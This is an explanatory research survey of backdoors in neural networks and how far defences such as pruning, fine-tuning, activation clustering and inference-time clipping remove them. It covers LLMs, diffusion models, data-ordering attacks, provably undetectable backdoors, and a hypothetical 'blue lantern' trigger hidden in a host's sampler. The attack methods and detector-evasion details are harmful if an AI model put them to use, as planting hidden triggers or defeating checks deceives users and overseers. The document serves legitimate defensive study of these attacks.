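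More clean data helped ANP remove backdoors. For invertible masks, it mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy, which was severe with two images per class. Even with 100 images per class, the best pruning method had no clear advantage over fine-tuning, since FT-SAM was slightly better at removing backdoors and had no median loss of accuracy.

ANP's results also varied considerably with the attack and the network design. Invertible masks were more consistent but did worse against some attacks, including Blend. In a small test on vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers, the masks reduced BadNets' success rate to between 2.2% and 6.9%, but the input-aware attack still succeeded at least 67% of the time.

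### When a backdoor stays dormant

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer produces the attacker's chosen result, but the network may still misclassify triggered images in other ways. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report a recovery measure, which is zero when the network correctly labels triggered images again. With 100 clean images per class, a fine-tuning method called SAU had a median attack success rate of 2.3% but a recovery score of 37.1. Invertible masks had a higher attack success rate (4.2%) but a better recovery score (21.2). Recovery matters more than the attack success rate for a stop sign with a sticker, because any wrong classification could be dangerous.

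The backdoor may also remain in the network without responding to its original trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu reported in 2024 that this was common in networks that defences appeared to have cleaned, and that slightly altered triggers could reactivate the backdoor. They proposed comparing the cleaned network's activations on triggered inputs with those of the original backdoored network. If the activations are still similar, the defence has probably stopped the backdoor from affecting the output without removing it. This comparison requires the trigger, so it is more useful to researchers testing a defence than to someone with a suspect model.

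Measuring whether a repair worked is harder for language models. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", and researchers count only that exact sentence. If the repaired model answers "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", the measured attack success rate falls to zero, but the user still gets no help. A better test would check whether the model answers the same requests equally well with and without the trigger.

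### Pruning attention heads and feed-forward units

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each have an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer processes each token's information separately. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes how much information every token takes from the others. A defender can prune whole attention heads or individual units in the feed-forward layers.

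*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune in BERT, a fairly small language model, used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The paper tests two subtle triggers. HiddenKiller rewrites a review with an unusual sentence structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

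The simplest strategy scores each head by how sensitive the error on clean reviews is to its weights:

I = Σ over batches of ‖∂L/∂W_key‖₂,

where W_key is one of the head's weight matrices. The defender prunes the heads with the lowest scores until accuracy falls below 85%, restores the most important heads from the last step, and fine-tunes the model. A second strategy combines this score with penalties on the weights during fine-tuning. The other four choose heads by the variance of their scores within each layer, at random, with reinforcement learning, or by how uncertain their outputs are.

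The researchers measured the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive. Against HiddenKiller, the gradient score gave the lowest rate, 31.7%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Against StyleBkd, reinforcement learning gave the lowest, 28.1%, compared with 35.4% for fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% with every strategy.

Pruning may have contributed little to these results. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning gave 33.4% and 28.2%, and the differences from the results with pruning were well within the variation between runs. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about 60,000 clean reviews, far more clean data than ANP needs. Some of the remaining errors would probably have occurred even without a backdoor, since the rewritten reviews may be harder to classify.

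#### Fine-pruning as a baseline

In their 2026 paper *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested fine-pruning on larger models, including GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their defence, LETHE, trains a clean model on a small share of the data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each request to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

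On two text classification tasks with five attacks, fine-pruning left attack success rates between 10.4% and 63.6%, averaging about 36%. LETHE brought every rate below 7%. Wanda, a pruning method designed to make models smaller, left rates between 40% and 99%.

Fine-pruning was most useful against CBA, an attack that requires several trigger words to appear together. After fine-tuning alone, CBA still worked at least 88% of the time in five of six tests, while fine-pruning reduced its success rate to between 14% and 55%. Against the other four attacks, fine-tuning alone usually did better.

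The results for generated text were much less consistent. Fine-pruning stopped one attack on GPT2-XL and Llama-2. Another attack on Llama-2 succeeded 3.5% of the time after fine-pruning, compared with 8.0% after LETHE. But on DeepSeek-R1, this second attack succeeded 85% of the time after fine-pruning, up from 75% without a defence. In a coding test on the original Llama, fine-pruning left 35% of attacks working and reduced the model's score on ordinary problems from 7.3% to zero.

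Three of the five classification attacks edit the model's weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten dormant neurons, without poisoning any training data. Activation clustering therefore has no poisoned examples to find, but pruning might still remove the edited neurons.

### Attention or feed-forward layers?

Several studies have linked backdoors to particular attention heads. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), some heads in backdoored models attend much more to the trigger's tokens than heads in clean models do. These heads may cause the hidden behaviour, or they may only detect the trigger.

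In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested the causal role of attention heads. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), they scored each head by the average effect of ablating it (disabling its contribution) on the attacker's chosen output. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating about 3% of the heads could be enough to suppress the backdoor behaviour. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making a single head in an important layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread its attention evenly over all tokens lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%.

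Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, reached a different conclusion with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They removed only the changes that poisoned training had made to the weights. If W₀ stands for the original weights, the backdoored model has

W = W₀ + ΔW_attention + ΔW_feed-forward.

The backdoor still worked when the researchers set ΔW_attention to zero, but setting ΔW_feed-forward to zero eliminated it. They had to remove the feed-forward changes from at least 12 consecutive blocks of the model's 32 to eliminate the backdoor, or from four to six if they also removed the attention changes. The backdoor also still worked when they shuffled the feed-forward changes between blocks. They concluded that many feed-forward layers store redundant copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's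 signal.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ablating a head removes everything it does, including what it learned before the attack, whereas removing ΔW_attention returns the head to its original state, in which it can still pass information about the trigger to later layers. A backdoor could therefore depend on ordinary attention heads to carry the signal and on altered feed-forward layers to produce the response. This explanation fits a 2026 study of language-switching backdoors, summarised by Bouger and colleagues, in which the heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those the model normally used to represent the output language.

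Researchers still disagree about how concentrated backdoors are. If a few attention heads carry a signal the backdoor needs, pruning them could work even when many feed-forward layers store the response. Li and Kim argue that backdoors in models trained to follow instructions can't be localised to a few heads. The studies used different models, triggers and behaviours, so both conclusions could be correct for the backdoors examined. A direct test would apply both kinds of removal to the same backdoored model.

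The backdoor's location in the model may also vary. An earlier study of smaller models, with up to 355 million parameters, found that the first few feed-forward layers mattered most. In *Backdoor Collapse*, adding a second backdoor to a model changed the most important layer from 18 to 4. Indirect measurements can also mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a component can receive a high score because it helps produce French text, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor that makes the model switch to French.

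#### Using a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

If backdoors spread across many layers, a defender may do better to look for what different backdoors have in common. Li and Kim plant their own backdoors in several copies of the suspect model and train matching copies on clean data. The difference between the two copies in each pair shows which weights the planted backdoor changed. The defender removes or resets the components that change consistently across pairs, then briefly fine-tunes the suspect model.

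Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found a reason why this might work. They measured the average change in a model's activations when a trigger was added to the same requests, and compared these changes across triggers. All the backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type caused very similar changes, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 (1 means the same direction). Some pairs of different types reached 0.6 to 0.8. They then planted a dummy backdoor and trained the model to ignore its trigger, which substantially weakened the unknown backdoor as well. The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, but doesn't have to know the trigger.

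Bouger and colleagues found that the effect sometimes extends to backdoors with different aims. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and removed them one at a time. Training the model to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed the backdoor that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

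## Sampling backdoors that change the weights

An attacker can bias the random draws made during training, or train an image generator to react to a pattern in its starting noise. Both attacks put the backdoor in the model's weights. The customer's dataset may still contain no poisoned examples, in which case activation clustering has nothing to detect. Pruning can act on the altered weights, but there is little evidence that it helps.

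### Batches chosen by an attacker

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The software draws a small batch of training examples at random, calculates how each weight affects the error on that batch, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with the next batch. The method assumes that batches are fair samples of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers rarely test this assumption. An attacker could interfere with the sampling through the operating system, the disk, the storage system or the software that picks the examples.

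The order of the batches matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Let θ₁ be the starting weights, η the step size and Lⱼ the error on batch j. After N steps, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁),

where ∇ is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and ∇² describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same for any order. The double sum depends on which batches came before which, so an attacker who controls the order can influence it.

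A ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 90.5%. Changing only the order of the batches lowered this to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual examples across batches, for instance by sorting them from easiest to hardest, lowered the best accuracy to between 26% and 31%, which the network reached in the first pass through the data, before the rearranging began. Any accuracy test would reveal this sabotage, though.

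To plant a backdoor, the researchers had to change which examples the model trained on as well as their order. Their attacker fills some batches with chosen genuine examples, repeating some and leaving others out. Each weight update depends only on the combined gradient of the whole batch, and a batch of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs can move the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of poisoned ones.

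They tested this on VGG16, another image network, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. The two triggers were a flag-like pattern over the whole image and a set of nine white lines. The attacker either could read the model during training or had to rely on a substitute model. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class, for three batch sizes. With ten classes, about 10% would be assigned to that class by chance.

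| Attack | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary poisoned examples | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Flag, attacker reads the model | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag, substitute model | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| White lines, attacker reads the model | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| White lines, substitute model | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as without an attack. But the backdoor was strong only with the flag, and even then the results varied between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the method mainly controls which wrong answer the network gives when it misclassifies an image far from its training data. A flag drawn across the whole picture creates that situation, but a small sticker might not.

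A defender who inspected the dataset would see only unaltered images with correct labels. Neither k-means group would contain poison, and exclusionary reclassification would normally accept both. If nobody had tampered with the defender's own random draws, the network the defender trained for the search wouldn't have the backdoor.

ANP could work in principle, since the finished network links the trigger to a class, but the researchers tested neither defence. A log of the batches might be more useful, because it would show the repeated and missing examples that the backdoor attack requires. However, the log would look complete if the attacker had only changed the order. The researchers recommend that developers keep evidence of where the randomness for choosing batches came from.

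### A backdoor in the initial weights

A network's random initial weights normally change a great deal during training, but a random-feature model keeps its first layer exactly as drawn. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used such a model to prove that tampering with the random draws can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Their model has one hidden layer. For an input x, hidden neuron i computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where the weights gᵢ come from a normal distribution and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier then answers yes or no according to the sign of

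Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data but draws the first layer from a different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding a small pattern based on that direction to any input reverses the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which reverses the answer.

Informally, the theorem is that if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then for any data distribution and any ε > 0, the trainer can plant a backdoor that no polynomial-time test can detect, even with full access to the classifier. For inputs of d numbers, the trigger changes at most about d^ε of them and moves the input by a distance of at most about d^ε.

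For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, d^ε is about 2.5. The paper puts the change needed to fool a classifier without a backdoor at about √d, which is 100 here. This comparison is rough because the theorem describes how these quantities grow, not their exact sizes.

#### The hardness assumption

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding short distances between its points is infeasible for any computer, including a quantum one, and they base new encryption standards on this belief. The proof uses a related problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y comes from a normal distribution, and has to decide whether z is just a random number between 0 and 1 or was calculated as

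z = γ(y·s) + e mod 1.

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a large constant, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. Earlier work had shown that this is as hard as the lattice problem, so anyone who could reliably tell the backdoored first layer from one without a backdoor could also solve the lattice problem.

#### What "undetectable" covers

The guarantee applies to tests that receive the architecture, every weight, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. It therefore covers activation clustering. If clustering flagged backdoored models noticeably more often than honest ones, it would provide a fast way to solve a problem that encryption depends on being hard. The researchers make the same argument about spectral signatures.

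The guarantee doesn't hold against someone who sees an input both with and without the trigger. The trigger is the same addition to every input, so subtracting the original from the triggered version reveals it, and the observer can then add it to any other input. The guarantee also doesn't cover networks whose first layer changes during training, which includes most networks in use. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their second construction, for one-layer ReLU networks, relies on a different hardness assumption.

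A theorem about detection doesn't rule out removal, so ANP might still seem worth trying. The design of the backdoor makes success unlikely. Suppose three hidden neurons output 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6 for some input, with output weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The total is

0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4,

so the answer is yes. The trigger reverses all three outputs, the total becomes −0.4, and the answer becomes no. If a defender cuts out the first neuron, the total is −0.5 without the trigger and 0.5 with it. The answer still flips. Every neuron carries the whole backdoor, so removing some of them leaves it in the rest. Retraining the output weights fails for the same reason, because the sum changes sign whatever the weights are. The paper reports no experiment with ANP, but the algebra leaves little room for pruning to help.

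A customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The backdoored model would pass this check unless the proof also covered the random draws.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four researchers later argued that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

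Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 doesn't ask for it directly. They pick a random number, say 60, and use the program to calculate three things:

- 17 + 60 = 77
- 25 − 60 = 65 (modulo 100)
- 77 + 65 = 42 (modulo 100)

The random number cancels out. Each call has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error is at most 45%. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct after enough repetitions. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer to 17 + 25 would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program to add those two numbers.

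The researchers apply the same approach to models that are accurate on average but may give wrong answers on inputs chosen by an attacker. If the true labels are close to a linear function of the input, a defender can work out the label for one input from the model's answers on several random ones. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so the model is usually right on it. The researchers prove similar results for polynomial functions, and for yes-or-no functions that a few simple patterns largely determine, such as shallow decision trees. The defender only has to query the model, without seeing its weights.

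These proofs assume nothing about the model that the defender can't verify, so they hold however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. But they make strong assumptions about the true labels, and the paper shows that no such method can work for every distribution of data. The rule that separates stop signs from speed limit signs in photographs, for example, is unlikely to be close to linear. The proofs also guarantee only that the defender gets nearly the same answer as from a clean model, and that answer can still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

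A simpler method averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper proved that averaging neutralises triggers that are small compared with the alterations. The 2024 paper explains that it is a weak defence in general, because an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs while barely affecting average accuracy.

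### Starting noise as the trigger

Image generators take random numbers as input, which gives an attacker a different way to plant a backdoor. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained as two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and the other network tries to tell those pictures from real ones. After training, the sampler only has to draw the list. An attacker can train the generator to produce a chosen picture whenever the list contains a trigger. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) cites an earlier attack of this kind called BAAAN.

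A diffusion model works in many small steps. During training, the software mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so x₁ is almost the original picture and the final x_T is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Training reduces the denoising error,

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²,

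where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

To generate a picture, the sampler draws the starting noise x_T from N(0, I), so every value in the grid comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At each step it removes a little of the noise the network predicts and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

#### BadDiffusion

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes BadDiffusion, an attack whose trigger is a faint image g, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, added to the starting noise. The sampler draws from N(g, I) instead of N(0, I), so the values are as random as before but their averages follow g. Without changing the sampler's code, the attacker trains the network to turn noise centred on g into one chosen picture and ordinary noise into ordinary pictures.

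The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 generator, publicly released by Google, for another 50 epochs. They tested two triggers, each with five target pictures, and measured the mean squared error between the generated and target pictures. For the original model, this error was between 0.106 and 0.338. When the attacker had modified 5% of the training examples (a poison rate of 5%), it was between 0.051 and 0.166. It fell below 0.01 at a poison rate of 10% and below 0.001 at 20%. The paper concludes that 5% is enough in most settings, but judging by these figures, the attack seems to become reliable at about 10%.

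A buyer's quality test would not have raised suspicion. The standard measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The original model scored 14.8, and the backdoored ones scored between 7.4 and 11.0 at a poison rate of 10%. The attack also worked on a generator of larger face images, where adding a pair of glasses to the noise made the model produce a picture of a cat.

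Ordinary starting noise almost never contains the trigger by chance, so the attacker has to supply the noise or tamper with the sampler that draws it. When the model is used to restore damaged pictures, the attacker can instead put the trigger in the damaged picture. Chou and colleagues found that this also produced the target.

#### Matching the attack to the sampler

TrojDiff, which appeared soon after, requires the attacker to have more control over the sampling process. Its starting noise has a shifted average and a smaller spread. In the paper's settings, the average follows a picture of Hello Kitty at 40% strength, and the standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1. The attacker also uses a modified sampler that accounts for the shift at every step.

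BadDiffusion doesn't need an altered sampler because its network learns to predict the noise together with a correction for the trigger, so an ordinary sampler removes both. TrojDiff's network predicts only the noise, so its altered sampler has to supply the correction. A defender could therefore find evidence of TrojDiff in both the weights and the sampling code.

In return, TrojDiff gives the attacker a wider choice of outputs. It can produce one fixed picture, a class from the model's normal training data (such as horses), or a class absent from that data (such as handwritten 8s). On CIFAR-10, a separate classifier labelled between 79.3% and 90.1% of the intended horses as horses, compared with 90.0% of real horse photographs. For handwritten 8s, the rate was above 99%. Image quality without the trigger hardly changed. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker control over the training process,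 so their results don't show that an attacker who could only add pictures to the dataset would succeed.

A weakness of BadDiffusion is that it was designed for samplers that add fresh noise at each step, whereas many faster ones are deterministic after the first draw. With DDIM, a common fast sampler, one BadDiffusion model missed its target by 0.128, almost as much as the original model did (0.148). With the standard sampler, it missed by 0.009.

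In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) traced this failure to the size of the correction. A deterministic sampler needs a correction twice as large as a sampler that adds fresh noise does. By choosing the right correction during training, they made the attack work with seven samplers in nine configurations, without changing the samplers' code. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of about 10% was again enough. A host can't rely on switching to a faster sampler, because the attacker may have trained for that one. The researchers also planted backdoors that respond to words in the user's request, but those don't involve the random draws.

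### Why activation clustering doesn't fit

The CIFAR-10 generators in these experiments were trained without labels, so activation clustering has no classes to use. The last hidden layer is also a less natural choice for clustering, because a diffusion model outputs a grid of predicted noise as large as the picture, and the same training picture passes through the network many times with different amounts of noise.

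A defender could invent a substitute, such as treating all the pictures as one class and comparing their activations at a fixed noise level, but would still need the poisoned examples. In BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff, the attacker controls the training process and publishes only the finished weights. The attacker changes both the training data and the training calculation, and can claim to have trained on a clean dataset. According to Chou and colleagues, traditional data poisoning doesn't work on diffusion models.

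If the defender somehow received the attacker's full training set, they might not need clustering. With a single target picture and a poison rate of 10%, one in ten examples would lead to the same image, and a search for duplicates would find it.

### ANP on a diffusion model

Chou and colleagues adapted ANP to test whether it could expose BadDiffusion. They expected a perturbed generator to drift towards the attacker's target image, much as a perturbed classifier drifts towards the attacker's target class. This would let a defender see the target without knowing the trigger.

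The natural replacement for ANP's classification error is the denoising error, which a defender can calculate from clean pictures and random noise. In the paper's description of the experiment, the researchers don't say which error they used. Multiplying a neuron's weights by 1 + δ, as in the original method, made the calculation unstable, so they instead multiplied the weights by a freely chosen factor within the budget. They also replaced the original optimiser with Adam, a widely used alternative, and tried three learning rates, which set how much each update changes the numbers being adjusted.

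They measured how far the recovered picture was from the true target. The table gives the lowest mean squared error in five epochs, followed by the error after the fifth.

| Poison rate | Learning rate 0.0002 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.114 / 0.163 | 0.030 / 0.106 | 0.038 / 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.037 / 0.106 | 0.031 / 0.106 | 0.064 / 0.064 |
| 50% | 0.071 / 0.106 | 0.013 / 0.106 | 0.047 / 0.047 |

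If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.013 means a typical pixel is off by about 0.11, so the picture might well be recognisable. At an error of 0.106, a typical pixel is off by about 0.33. An error of 0.106 appears so often because the recovered picture tended to collapse to plain black. At a poison rate of 50% and the middle learning rate, the error fell steadily to 0.013 in the third epoch and then jumped to 0.106 in the fourth.

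Doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 could ruin the result from the start. With the doubled rate and a poison rate of 5%, the error rose in every epoch. Runs at the lowest learning rate avoided this failure but recovered the target less accurately at the higher poison rates. A larger perturbation budget usually helped.

The lowest errors also overstate how well the method works, because finding the best epoch requires the true target. A real defender would have to look at the pictures from each epoch and decide whether any seemed suspicious. Chou and colleagues concluded that ANP is an unstable way to detect backdoors in diffusion models.

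They didn't report what happens when a defender prunes the suspicious neurons, so whether ANP can remove a diffusion backdoor is still unknown. The defender would need a way to choose the pruning threshold and would have to check that the pruned model still produced good pictures.

### Clipping values during sampling

The same researchers came across a much simpler defence by accident. At each step, the sampler can use the predicted noise to estimate the finished picture:

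x̃₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ.

Pixel values in a real picture lie between −1 and 1 on the model's scale. Inference-time clipping sets any estimate outside this range to the nearest limit before the sampler continues. The host can do this without having clean data, knowing the trigger or changing the weights.

With a grey box as the trigger, a hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%, clipping raised the error from 0.00001 to 0.109, and the model no longer produced the hat. Image quality barely changed, with an FID of 8.90 compared with 8.89. The researchers suspected that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns the process to ordinary generation, but they left the details to future work.

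Heavier poisoning partly overcame the defence. For another target, the error after clipping fell from 0.053 at a poison rate of 10% to 0.027 at 70%, so the output came closer to the attacker's picture. The paper's figures for 90% contradict its other results and look like a misprint. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew about clipping could probably design an attack that avoids it.

Their tests of VillanDiffusion the following year were less encouraging. Clipping preserved image quality only with the original sampler. With most of the deterministic samplers, ordinary images became noticeably worse and the backdoor usually kept working.

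The two tests may not have clipped the same thing. The first clipped the estimate of the finished picture. Chou and colleagues describe the second as clipping every intermediate grid. About 32% of the values in ordinary starting noise lie outside −1 to 1, and clipping them would harm any model, backdoored or not. Some of the lost quality could therefore come from how Chou and colleagues applied the defence, but this wouldn't explain why the backdoor survived.

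### Testing the noise itself

A host that can see the starting noise could test it for the trigger with ordinary statistics. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the trigger is a box of 14 × 14 pixels that raises each of its 588 numbers by 0.5. Without the trigger, the average of those 588 numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√588, or about 0.04, so the trigger would make the average about 12 standard deviations too high. Even a host that didn't know where to look would find the average of the whole grid more than five standard deviations too high. An attacker could avoid the whole-grid test with a pattern that raises some values and lowers others by the same total amount.

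TrojDiff's noise would be easier to spot. Its standard deviation is about 0.6 when TrojDiff blends a picture into the whole grid, whereas the measured standard deviation of 3,072 draws of clean noise is almost always between 0.96 and 1.04.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) tried to make the trigger harder to find by using an optimiser to choose a shift too small for a person to see in the noise. They also describe a version that draws a new shift each time, meant to defeat detectors that search for one pattern that works on every input. But noise that looks normal to a person can still fail a statistical test. The second version, as the paper defines it, adds a random shift with variance 1 to noise with variance 1. The total would have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, which a host could detect from a single grid.

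A user who has the weights but never sees triggered noise will have a harder time finding the backdoor. They could look for a shift in the noise that makes the generator produce the same picture from many different draws, since an ordinary generator should produce varied ones. This might expose a backdoor with one fixed target, but it would work less well against TrojDiff's horses, which vary as much as ordinary pictures of horses do.

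## Sampling backdoors that leave the weights unchanged

A host that runs a language model also runs the sampler, the code that picks each word, so the host can add a backdoor to that code without changing the model. Activation clustering and ANP can't find such a backdoor because their calculations don't involve the sampler.

### What each defence takes as input

Write θ for the model's weights and S for the sampler. For a request x, the sampler uses the model's probabilities, p_θ(x), and a random number u to pick the next token:

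next token = S(p_θ(x), x, u).

The sampler receives x as well because many samplers use the earlier text, for example to make repeated words less likely.

Let D be the training data and C the clean set. Activation clustering computes its groups from D and θ, and ANP computes its masks from θ and C:

groups = AC(D, θ)

masks = ANP(θ, C).

Neither formula contains S, so if an attacker only replaces S with an altered sampler S′, both methods do the same calculations on the same numbers.

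Both methods make random draws of their own (k-means for its starting centres, ANP for its starting perturbations), so two runs can differ a little. But the chance of an alarm is the same for both samplers:

P(alarm | S′) = P(alarm | S).

Suppose activation clustering wrongly flags 5% of honest systems. It will also flag 5% of systems that differ from them only in the sampler. A defender who estimated a 2% chance of an altered sampler before clustering should therefore keep that estimate afterwards, unless they think that people who alter samplers also tend to poison data.

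If an attacker controls the random number generator on the machine where the defender runs ANP, the attacker could supply bad starting perturbations and make ANP less effective. Running ANP on a separate machine avoids this problem but doesn't help the defender find the altered sampler.

The same reasoning covers spectral signatures, fine-pruning and the later pruning methods, which all work from some combination of data, weights and clean examples.

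### Two samplers for one model

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. An unaltered sampler draws from these probabilities. The altered sampler does the same unless the request contains the phrase "blue lantern", in which case it returns the third most probable token.

For simplicity, we assume that the phrase doesn't change the model's probabilities. On requests that contain the phrase, the unaltered sampler returns "moon" 10% of the time and the altered one always returns it.

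A defender who searches the training data will find no poisoned examples, because nobody trained the model to react to "blue lantern". The activations behind the sampled token also match those of a clean system, even when the request contains the trigger, because the network finishes its calculation before the sampler starts. A defender who learned the phrase therefore still couldn't find the backdoor by studying those activations. Later activations will differ once the context contains "moon" instead of "mat", but they would differ in the same way if a clean sampler had happened to draw "moon".

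ANP also produces the same masks whether or not the sampler has been altered, and applying them doesn't remove the backdoor. If pruning shifts the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the altered sampler still returns the third token whenever the trigger is present, as it would with any other set of masks. The network has no backdoor neurons to prune, so the main effect of pruning is the loss of accuracy that ANP can cause even in a clean model.

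#### Changing the code or changing the number

The attacker could also tamper with only the random number u. If the attacker sets u to 0.95 whenever the trigger is present, the unmodified sampler returns "moon".

Controlling only the random number u gives the attacker less control than rewriting the sampler. Many hosts use top-k sampling, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, "mat" has a probability of 0.67 and "sofa" 0.33, so no value of u produces "moon". With k = 1, the sampler always returns "mat" and the random number has no effect. An attacker who rewrites the sampler can ignore these settings and return any token, even one the model gave almost no probability.

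A backdoor in the weights changes the probabilities themselves, so it behaves differently. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models backdoored through poisoned examples, using different values of k and temperature (a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens). When 0.5% or 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate stayed above 94% and varied by less than a percentage point. Changing the sampler's settings had little effect because the models gave the attacker's token a much higher score than any other.

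Anyone who can read the probabilities could therefore find such a backdoor by comparing them with and without the trigger. If the sampler has been altered instead, this comparison shows nothing unusual, but the chosen tokens don't match the probabilities. For example, if "moon" has a probability of 0.1, the chance that an unaltered sampler would return it for ten triggered requests in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

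### What the argument leaves open

Even so, an altered sampler might not be hard to find. A programmer who reads its code might notice the rule about "blue lantern" within minutes. Someone who collects enough outputs might also notice the pattern, but only if some of their requests contain the trigger.

Unlike the undetectability theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, the argument doesn't depend on an unproven assumption about lattice problems. But it shows only that tests can't detect the backdoor if they examine neither the sampler nor its outputs.

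It also applies only if the attacker changes neither the data nor the weights, so it doesn't cover image generators trained to react to special starting noise.

### Tampered random number generators

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that tampering with a random number generator can seriously mislead the users of an unaltered model. They attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an image won't change its classification.

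Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The more often the copies agree, the larger the change that the method certifies as harmless. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a cautious estimate of the share of copies in the most common class, p_B is the same for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. An attacker can therefore inflate the certificate by choosing noise that makes the copies agree more often.

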